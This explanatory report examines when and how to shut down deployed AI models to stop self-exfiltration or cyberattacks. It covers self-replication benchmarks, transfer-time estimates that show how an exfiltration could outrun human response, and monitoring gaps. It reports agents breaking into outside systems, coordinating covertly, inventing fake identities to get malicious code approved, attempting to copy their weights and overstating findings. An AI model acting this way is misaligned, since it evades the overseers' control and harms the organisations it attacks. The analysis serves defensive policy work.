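# Shutting down a deployed AI model to stop self-exfiltration or a cyberattack: reasons, conditions and costs

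## Deployed models and what it means to shut one down

A deployed AI model is one that people already use for real work, as opposed to one still in training or testing. Shutting it down means stopping every running copy, temporarily or permanently. If the model screens card payments for fraud, watches a company's network for intruders or helps a hospital set drug doses, shutting it down could lose millions of dollars or cause deaths. But the same model, if left running, might help someone attack computer networks, or help an AI copy itself without authorization to computers its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. One way to reduce the harm from a shutdown is to keep a fallback, a weaker but more trustworthy system, ready to take over.

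What there is to switch off is less obvious than the word "shutdown" suggests.

### What runs when a model runs

A current AI model is a network of simple, connected computing units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection until the network's outputs are good enough. These strengths are usually called weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. After training, the weights are a very large file of numbers, which does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and gives it an input. Running the model this way is called inference, and each running copy is called an instance. A popular model has many instances running at once, all with the same weights, and stopping one leaves the others running.

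Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading freely downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model (one near the limit of current ability) takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Serving millions of customers takes far more, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without most of the equipment used to train it, so it matters a great deal where the weights are.

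A model only produces outputs, so it needs other software around it to get anything done. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Such a system becomes an agent when it has tools, such as a browser or a command line, and a task with many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working with little or no human oversight.

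*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, distinguishes the model from the software that carries out its requests. When an agent sends an email, the model only writes the request, and a separate, conventional program that holds the account password sends it. People can therefore stop the inference, or they can cut off the program by revoking its password or closing its connection. Cutting off the program works whatever the model writes, provided that people know which passwords the program holds.

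The operator is whoever controls the servers that run the model. This is often the developer, but it may be a cloud company instead. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, treats it as normal for one firm to train a model and another to serve it.

### Models that can be recalled and models that cannot

Anthropic's Claude runs on servers that answer customers' questions over the internet. Customers never receive the weights, so they lose access to the model if the operators stop the service. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, and anyone can download them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this kind of release as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Even if the company removes its download page, the copies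 people have already downloaded will keep working.

Researchers differ somewhat on how complete this loss of control is. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in large data centres, which governments can act on. Barnett is more pessimistic, because a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Both can be right, because closing data centres could end a mass service built on an open model but would not affect a small group running a few copies of its own. Which case matters more depends on how many copies the harm requires.

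A closed model whose weights have leaked is in much the same position as an open-weight model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI system stays inside data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread widely across personal computers.

### Why there is no single plug

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI compares an AI kill switch to the one big switch that turns off all the machines in a factory, but says that for AI such a switch is still more an aspiration than a reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says in the same article that cutting off one site is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), but that doing the same worldwide is almost impossible.

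Shutting down a model like Claude may mean cutting off access in several places. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's cloud, AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two separate ways to use Claude there, either through Anthropic's own platform with Amazon's login and billing or through an Amazon service named Bedrock. Microsoft also hosts Claude on its Azure cloud, and Google Cloud offers it too.

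On Bedrock, the developer does not control the machines. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns, one for every developer in every region where Bedrock is available, and the developers have no access to those accounts. If so, Anthropic cannot stop Claude on Bedrock itself and needs Amazon to do it. Google Cloud advertises automatic failover, which moves work to other machines when some of them fail, so shutting down one machine need not interrupt the service.

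Developers also run copies of their models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how leading companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also use a version of a public model with fewer safety filters than the one on sale. Taking down the public service leaves these internal copies running unless the company stops them too.

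Agents are harder to shut down because work they have already scheduled or delegated can continue after the model stops. Suppose an agent schedules a script for midnight and sends instructions to another company's agent. If the operator stops the model at eleven, the script still runs at midnight, and the other agent still has its instructions. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where heat and pressure remain after the power goes off, so operators must close things down in a set order. A clean stop of an agent similarly has to deal with each scheduled job and each message already sent. Perez also notes that the developer, the business using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of such a system, but none of them can halt all of it.

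*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them as well. It adds that a distributed system can still be controlled through isolation, monitoring and agreed shutdown procedures. But people have to design those procedures for the whole process, including any parts that can continue without the model.

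### The range of responses

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapt incident-response practice from cybersecurity for AI developers who discover a danger after release. They list five classes of response: four narrower measures, then shutdown. The list applies only to models whose developer, or another upstream party, still controls access; they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. The table's example is an imaginary dental practice that uses a model to answer patients' emails and book appointments.

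| Response | What the developer does | What keeps running | What the dental practice notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Bans particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | The full model, for everyone who still has access | Nothing: the developer has banned a swindler who wrote scam emails with the same model |
| Access limits | Caps the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Every ability of the model, at a lower volume | Monday's pile of emails takes until the afternoon |
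| Feature restrictions | Filters outputs, shortens the text that the model can handle at once, or limits how far it acts on its own | All the other features | The assistant still drafts replies, but a receptionist has to press "send" |
| Use-case restrictions | Forbids high-stakes uses, offers narrower versions of the model, or cuts off some tools | The model, in the uses that remain | Booking goes on as usual, and questions about painkiller doses go to the dentist |
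| Shutdown | Stops all inference of the model | Other models, and any tasks that agents have already set going | The assistant stops answering, and the receptionist takes bookings by phone |

The narrower measures have gaps that the table does not show. A ban depends on how well the developer can tell users apart, and O'Brien and colleagues note that people who reach a model through another company's app are harder to identify. An hourly cap reduces the number of answers but does not make any single answer less capable. Feature restrictions often leave the underlying ability in the weights. For example, further training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove its ability to produce them. A jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, can then make it produce those outputs.

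Developers can combine these measures. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company caps prompts per hour for everyone except an approved group of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. Limiting access to an approved list of a handful of users can also come close to a shutdown. Some measures can trigger automatically, which suits failures that happen too fast for a person to catch, and others can wait for a human decision.

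O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" for four different acts. A company can pull the model from the market, along with earlier versions if it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. It can cut the power to the hardware that hosts the model. It can decommission the model, which includes destroying data or equipment. Or it can impose a moratorium, under which the model does not return until independent reviewers approve. Market removal may leave the developer's internal instances running, and cutting the power at one site does not affect other sites. A moratorium governs the model's return but does not itself stop a running model.

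Companies have pulled models before. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues add that neither was available long enough for many users to come to depend on it, so we can learn little from them about stopping a model that thousands of businesses have built into their work.

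### Suspension, withdrawal and deletion

A model can stop running while its weights remain in storage. In a temporary suspension, the operator stops inference and expects to resume. In a permanent withdrawal, the developer ends the service with no plan to bring it back but keeps the weights. In a deletion, the developer erases the weights.

A withdrawal can become a suspension if the developer later restores the model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, recalls that OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought the older model back after a public outcry. OpenAI could do so because it still had the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly for research on past models and partly to avoid "irreversibly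 closing any doors." Retiring a model also doesn't always end access to it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to outside developers.

Complete deletion is irreversible and the hardest of the three to confirm. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves numerous snapshots, so there are many files to find. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a developer might erase every copy and still be unable to prove it to anyone else.

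After a model is stopped, both its weights and its logs are worth keeping. Investigators can use the weights to run the model again in isolation, reproduce the behaviour that caused alarm and test whether a repair works. They can use the logs, which record the model's inputs, outputs and tool actions, to trace which accounts and machines an agent touched and which tasks it left behind, and so find out whether the stop was complete. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under a federal shutdown order to preserve both weights and operating records.

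Logs are the easier of the two to lose, because they may never have been stored. AWS's *Data retention* page describes a Bedrock setting under which Amazon writes no requests or responses to durable storage and shares none with the developer. Another setting, required for some models, lets Amazon retain and share them. How much an investigator will find on Bedrock therefore depends on which setting the customer chose, perhaps months earlier and for privacy reasons.

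Haggstrom opposes a blanket promise to keep a model's weights. If a model turns out after release to have extremely dangerous abilities in cyberattack or in building biological weapons, the stored file is itself a hazard, because an outsider could steal it or an AI could exfiltrate it. Haggstrom thinks the developer should then be free to destroy it. As a compromise, a reader of the essay suggested keeping the file in an offline, heavily guarded store, where researchers could study the model for a while before deleting it on a fixed date. Taking the file offline would remove the network route that an AI needs to copy it, but would protect less against a thief with inside help. If a copy has already left the developer's control, deleting the original does not remove that copy, and it deprives investigators of their evidence.

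## Self-exfiltration and how a running model could aid it

Self-exfiltration is an AI copying its own weights, without authorization, to computers its developer does not control. If an engineer tells an agent to back up a model on a partner's servers, the copy is authorized and so does not count. Nor does it count if an agent moves its weights from one of the developer's clusters to another on its own initiative, because the developer can still switch off both clusters. An agent that steals a different model's weights is also outside the definition.

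Researchers often write about self-replication instead, which overlaps with self-exfiltration. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision. An agent could self-replicate entirely inside its developer's data centre, or exfiltrate its weights to a server where nobody ever runs them. For an AI to run beyond its developer's reach, its weights must get out and something must then run them.

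### Cases that look similar

People steal weights too. A spy or a disgruntled employee might copy the file to a drive and leave with it. The developer loses control of that copy just as fully, but a shutdown would have prevented the theft only if the model was helping the thief. A thief also usually wants to keep control of the stolen copy, whereas nobody may control a copy that an AI sent out.

In most of the "escapes" in the news during 2026, an agent acted outside its test environment while the model's weights stayed where they were. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Quartz (2026) reported that they had used four accounts on four outside services. The model was still running on OpenAI's machines, so stopping inference would have stopped the agents, though not anything they had left behind.

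An agent can also copy only its instructions and its software, often called a harness, which are far smaller than the model's weights. If the agent installs them on a rented server, a second agent starts there. The second agent still calls the original model over the internet, so it stops working when that model stops, unless it can switch to another model. The AI security lab Irregular has seen agents switch models without a human telling them to, Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

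The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the weights alone may not be the agent, since its goals may also depend on shared memory, context or a swarm of subagents. If so, it is "far from clear" that the agent has escaped when its weights have. This matters to whether an agent would have any reason to copy its weights, but much less to the danger once they are copied, because anyone who finds the weights can give them a new harness and new goals.

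Finally, an AI can run without permission while staying on its developer's own computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR, an independent evaluator, examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. The developer can still cut the power to such a deployment, but someone first has to know that it exists, and an order to stop "all instances" would miss any that nobody has listed.

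### Four ways a running model could help

An instance with access to the model's weights could aid self-exfiltration most directly by copying them out. A chat assistant that answers customers normally has no connection to the weight files, but an agent that manages training runs inside the company may need to read them. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, along with credentials for several internal systems.

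A shutdown closes this route only if it stops the internal instances and those at any partner that holds the weights. Partly for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers be careful about such partners. Stopping only the public service leaves these instances running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the July break-in as an internal research prototype never meant for release, so taking ChatGPT offline would not have stopped it.

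Instances that do security and engineering work could also aid self-exfiltration. If a developer uses its own model to review code changes and read other agents' logs, one instance could approve a change that opens a path to the weights, or another could see a large transfer and not report it. Either failure could be a simple oversight, but instances do sometimes cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

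A shutdown therefore has to include the reviewing and monitoring instances. Switching them off leaves nobody watching, possibly while a transfer is under way, so the developer needs people or a different model ready to take over monitoring before it stops those instances.

Instances elsewhere could also support an escaped copy, which would need someone to rent servers, pass the identity checks and pay the bill. Any instance with a browser and a payment card might do this, including one that works for an unsuspecting customer. Agents have already left resources for one another. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent left behind online accounts and instructions for reusing them during tests of models' hacking ability in July 2026. Later agents found and used them. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not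 escaped containment, and none of them copied any weights.

Blocking this kind of help requires the widest shutdown, covering every instance that can act on the outside world, whether the developer or a cloud company runs it. This shutdown probably also achieves the least, because another company's model or a human accomplice could rent the same server, and a server that an agent has already paid for keeps running after the agent stops. Closing the accounts would often do more good and cause much less disruption.

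Lastly, a system that has already escaped may keep calling the running public service. It might be a harness with no weights of its own, or a small model that sends its hardest problems to a stronger one. Even a full copy of the same model might do this, because it may have only a few chips while the service has many thousands. Cutting off this help would mean shutting down the service at every cloud company that sells it. Banning the account that makes the calls would work only until the system finds another. But a copy with its own weights and enough chips can continue without the service.

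### What models have managed in tests

In 2025 AISI researchers introduced *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. It divides replication into four jobs: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, getting a copy running on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models, which could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out past simple security, but struggled to pass banks' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models, all now well over a year old, posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

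AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

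AISI explains that when replication is tested as separate tasks, a model that cannot do all of them probably cannot replicate by itself, but a model that passes every one might still fail to put them together.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade published a test of the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt and a target computer running a web application with a known type of security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, get login details, copy a model and its harness to the target, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

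Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. When the researchers let it continue from machine to machine, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt, breaking in through a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

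Claude and GPT models did the same task, but they installed the weights of a Qwen model because they have no access to their own. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to about 15%.

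The results for Claude and GPT are evidence that leading models can install a large model on a machine they have broken into, but not that they can take their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose security is far stronger than the test machines'. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences, and its login details were stored where a real company would rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target, whereas an agent outside the test would have to find a poorly defended server with suitable chips, a step that Air and colleagues think is the main bottleneck. However, the newest models tested date from early 2026, and AISI was already testing stronger ones by July.

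A model that could exfiltrate itself would not necessarily try. Air and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Claude 3 Opus attempted to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that setting, the rate was 0.5%. As of December 2025, AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident did take actions that nobody had asked for, such as inventing fake identities to get malicious code approved, but they did so to finish an assigned task. An agent might likewise try to copy weights if that looked useful for finishing a task, even if it had no wish to survive.

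As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a frontier model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a developer might not notice a copy or might not announce it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses "escape" for models that got out of internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other companies. Those incidents were serious, but the weights stayed in place.

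Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" and in 2026 dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

### How long the copying takes

Model weights are large and take time to send, which gives the developer a chance to step in before the transfer finishes. Once the whole file has left, the exfiltration can't be undone.

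Theuploading time is the file's size in bits (eight per byte) divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The sizes and speeds below are illustrative, because developers do not publish the size of their best closed models and the speed depends on the slowest link between the two ends. The 119-gigabyte file is the larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used.

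| Connection speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Part of the terabyte sent after 30 minutes | Time to send 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2% | 2.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 23% | 16 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it | Under 2 minutes |

Suppose that people need 30 minutes to understand an alarm and stop the model. At 100 megabits per second, they have most of a day to spare. At 1 gigabit per second, they stop the transfer with about three quarters of the terabyte unsent. That is a success if nothing later resumes the transfer, because a quarter of the weights is not a working model. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer finishes 17 minutes before they stop the model, and only an automatic cut-off would have helped. The smaller file would also be fully sent before they act at 1 gigabit per second.

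These 30 minutes run from the start of the copying, but people can respond only once they know about it, which can take days. In AISI's incident, the alarm came on July 28, and AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. In three days, a terabyte could have been sent three times over at the slowest speed in the table. The alarm came from general security monitoring, since nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

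The comparison is a little unfair, because an outgoing transfer of a terabyte is easier to notice than an agent opening accounts. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs that could reveal a self-replicating agent. They also note that AI companies routinely move large models, so a transfer may look like ordinary work. They cite a 2024 industry figure that the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

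A developer can delay self-exfiltration by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Cutting the speed to a tenth makes the copying take ten times as long. This works even if the developer doesn't know which instance might misbehave, but the delay won't help much if nobody is monitoring for an attempt.

### After a copy is out

Once a copy has escaped, the developer may not know where it is or who owns the computer it is running on, and the owner may not know it is there. Switching off the original model then only stops the original from helping the copy.

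How serious a self-exfiltration is depends on whether people can regain control of the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses this definition and treats the two cases as different problems. When regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain and then remove the AI. When it is impossible, no such plan can work, and only measures taken beforehand are useful, such as hardening power plants to prevent an AI from ever reaching that point.

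Recovery may still be fairly manageable right after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which the AI is already independent but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. If the only copy is on one rented server, the server's owner can switch it off. The window closes as the AI makes more copies. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and a finished copy did not depend on the machine it came from.

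Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest class affects at most one data centre and includes cases that a developer can stop alone. The next involves shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting parts of the network. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. On this scale, stopping a model before its weights get out belongs in the mildest class, even if it badly disrupts customers.

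Even after an AI is contained, dormant copies might remain on scattered devices, and the AI can spread again if people restore the network before finding them all. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that measures against an AI actively resisting should stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. An automatic circuit breaker, like the ones that pause stock markets, suits accidents better, because people can reset it quickly once they fix the cause.

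In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against a catastrophic AI that had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, ordinary building walls would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

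The internet would be hard to shut down because it has so much redundancy. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and most of the large network companies that carry the bulk of its traffic are outside the United States. The servers behind the domain name system are an easier target, since American organisations run most of them, but a capable AI might not need domain names to find other machines. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Vermeer also considers releasing simpler AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or use up its computing power, but judges both ideas speculative and possibly dangerous. None of the three options looks reliable.

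Vermeer assumes a highly capable AI that has already spread worldwide and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so the analysis does not prove that a single escaped copy is unstoppable. Cutting power would be the obvious first move against a copy on one server, but responders would need to know where to go and whom to call. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played U.S. officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. Until officials know that, they may not know which developer's model they are dealing with.

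## Cyberattacks and how a running model could aid them

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into other people's computers without permission, or to steal, alter or block what is on them. A model can help with one while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the operator can switch it off at any point during the attack. Doing so stops the model's help, but it doesn't recover stolen data or repair damaged systems.

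A running model could aid an attack in three ways. A person may use it as a tool. An agent may attack someone unasked while pursuing an ordinary task. Instances inside customers' networks may also act together against those customers, or stop defending them. These cases call for quite different responses. For example, banning an attacker's account would not stop an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest customer.

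### A person uses the model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

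Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people in the group chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, one person could supervise several break-ins at once.

The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. But this was over a year ago, and newer models may need less checking.

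Over ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations, but it did not shut Claude down. This seems reasonable, since the attackers were a small set of users and a shutdown would have cut off everyone else. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse data from its investigation, so stopping every instance would have slowed the investigators. There was also evidence that the group had already given other teams lasting access to some networks, and neither a ban nor a shutdown would have removed those teams.

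In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or the more capable Mythos class, and it was one of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). Shutting down Anthropic's strongest models would therefore have prevented none of the cyberattacks in that report. This is only modest evidence about Fable 5, because it came out in June 2026 and attackers had little time to use it.

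### An agent attacks on its own

In June 2026, an agent running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or gained lasting access.

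Nobody noticed the breach as it happened, so nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company emailed the Australian agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation.

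The user's request was innocent in this case, so a filter for malicious requests would not have flagged it, and there was no attacker to ban. A developer has to watch what the agent does and be able to stop it before the harm is done.

Other companies' models have also attacked outside systems without being asked. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, though AISI knew of no real-world harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. If several companies' models behave this way, shutting down one of them removes only part of the danger.

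These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents attack in everyday use. A model in a hacking test has been told to hack something, so attacking the wrong target is a smaller departure from its instructions than it would be for a model told to write a report. The Medicare breach is more worrying in this respect because the model's task had nothing to do with hacking.

### The defenders can no longer be trusted

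Suppose thousands of companies use the same model to watch their networks for intruders, and the developer receives credible reports that instances of this model are planning an attack together. The instances watching these networks have the same weights as the ones reported, and they already have access to the networks. They could use that access to join the attack, or they could choose not to report it.

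If a model used to detect intruders stopped reporting them, the failure would be hard to notice, because a lack of reports might also mean there were no intruders. Asking the model to investigate itself wouldn't settle the matter. The developer could instead give the defence work to an older model, ask customers to put their own security staff on call, and bring the suspect model back only after finding and fixing the cause.

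Banning users would not help here, because the customers have done nothing wrong. If the fault lies in the weights, every instance may share it, so this is the strongest case of the three for stopping the whole model. But stopping it would leave thousands of networks without their usual defense just as an attack might be starting.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of instances turning on customers in this way. The closest case is OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion in July, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, but they were running in the company's own tests. Companies also don't yet rely on AI defenders as heavily as in the example. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has warned that ideas for autonomous AI defence are not yet mature enough to depend on.

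That may change. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of networks in which some agents search for weaknesses while others detect and contain break-ins as they happen. If more companies adopt such systems, a single faulty model could expose more networks.

Outsiders can also turn a company's own AI against it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers can trick internal AI tools into taking unauthorized actions. The FBI advises that any tool that reads untrusted material should need a person's approval before it makes payments or changes records. This limits the damage without shutting down the model behind the tool.

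### Uplift: what the model adds

Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond what other available tools provide. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, shutting the model down does little to stop the attack.

Anthropic uses the word somewhat differently, to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. This is a good way to study how AI in general has affected crime, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to shut down one model. The invented figures below, for the number of companies that two attackers could break into each month, show why.

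| Attacker | With no AI | With the best other model they can get | With the model in question | Gain over no AI | Gain over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced gang | 4 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Beginner | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The gang gains more from the model than the beginner does, compared with having no AI. But if the developer shuts the model down, the gang switches to another one and loses only one break-in a month, while the beginner loses four. A shutdown would therefore prevent more of the beginner's break-ins, at least until easier tools become available. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees evidence of such gains in Anthropic's reports and describes AI enabling attackers with little skill to work at the level of far more capable ones.

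A model's uplift depends on how severe the attacks it adds are, as well as how many there are. A model that adds a single attack a year has large uplift if that attack cuts off a country's electricity and no other available model could have helped with it.

The comparison also changes over time. A model's uplift falls when a free model catches up with it, and a new model may start well ahead of everything else. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" on December 1, 2026, after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test. The test had no flaw planted in it for the models to find. An assessment of uplift from even a few months earlier may therefore be too low. The comparison should also include only what attackers can get, so a stronger model offered only to a few trusted organisations doesn't count.

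Suppose two companies sell models that help attackers equally well. Neither model gives attackers much uplift over the other, so shutting down just one would achieve almost nothing because attackers would switch. Shutting down both, however, might prevent many attacks. Low uplift is therefore a good reason not to shut down one model alone, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless together.

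### Judging a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak may get much more help from a model. But jailbreaks vary greatly, and a developer who suspended a model over every one could hardly offer it at all. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets only these probably innocent requests past the filters, so it is nearly harmless. Anthropic classes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. Harmful jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking a specific dangerous task, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them.

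Anthropic proposes four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to two hypothetical jailbreaks. The first gets a model to point out mistakes in a single outdated program for online shops, and has become popular on social media. The second unlocks everything the model can do to help an attacker, but so far only the developer and the researcher who reported it know about it.

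| Criterion | What it measures | Online-shop jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low: free models find the same mistakes | High: it saves even experts weeks of work |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | Low: one program | High: the whole class |
| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Low: it takes a skilled person many tries | High: it works the first time |
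| Discoverability | How easily someone can get hold of it | High: it is all over social media | Low: one researcher has it |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while the other two criteria describe how soon that could become a real problem. The online-shop jailbreak may get more news coverage, but a patch is enough because an attacker who learns of it gains almost nothing, however many people share it.

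The universal jailbreak might also need only a patch if the developer can fix it while it is still secret. But if someone posts it online before the fix is ready, its discoverability goes from low to high within hours, and anyone can use it on the first try. The developer then has good reason to do more than work on a patch. It could temporarily block all cybersecurity requests, or suspend the model if it can't separate those requests from the rest.

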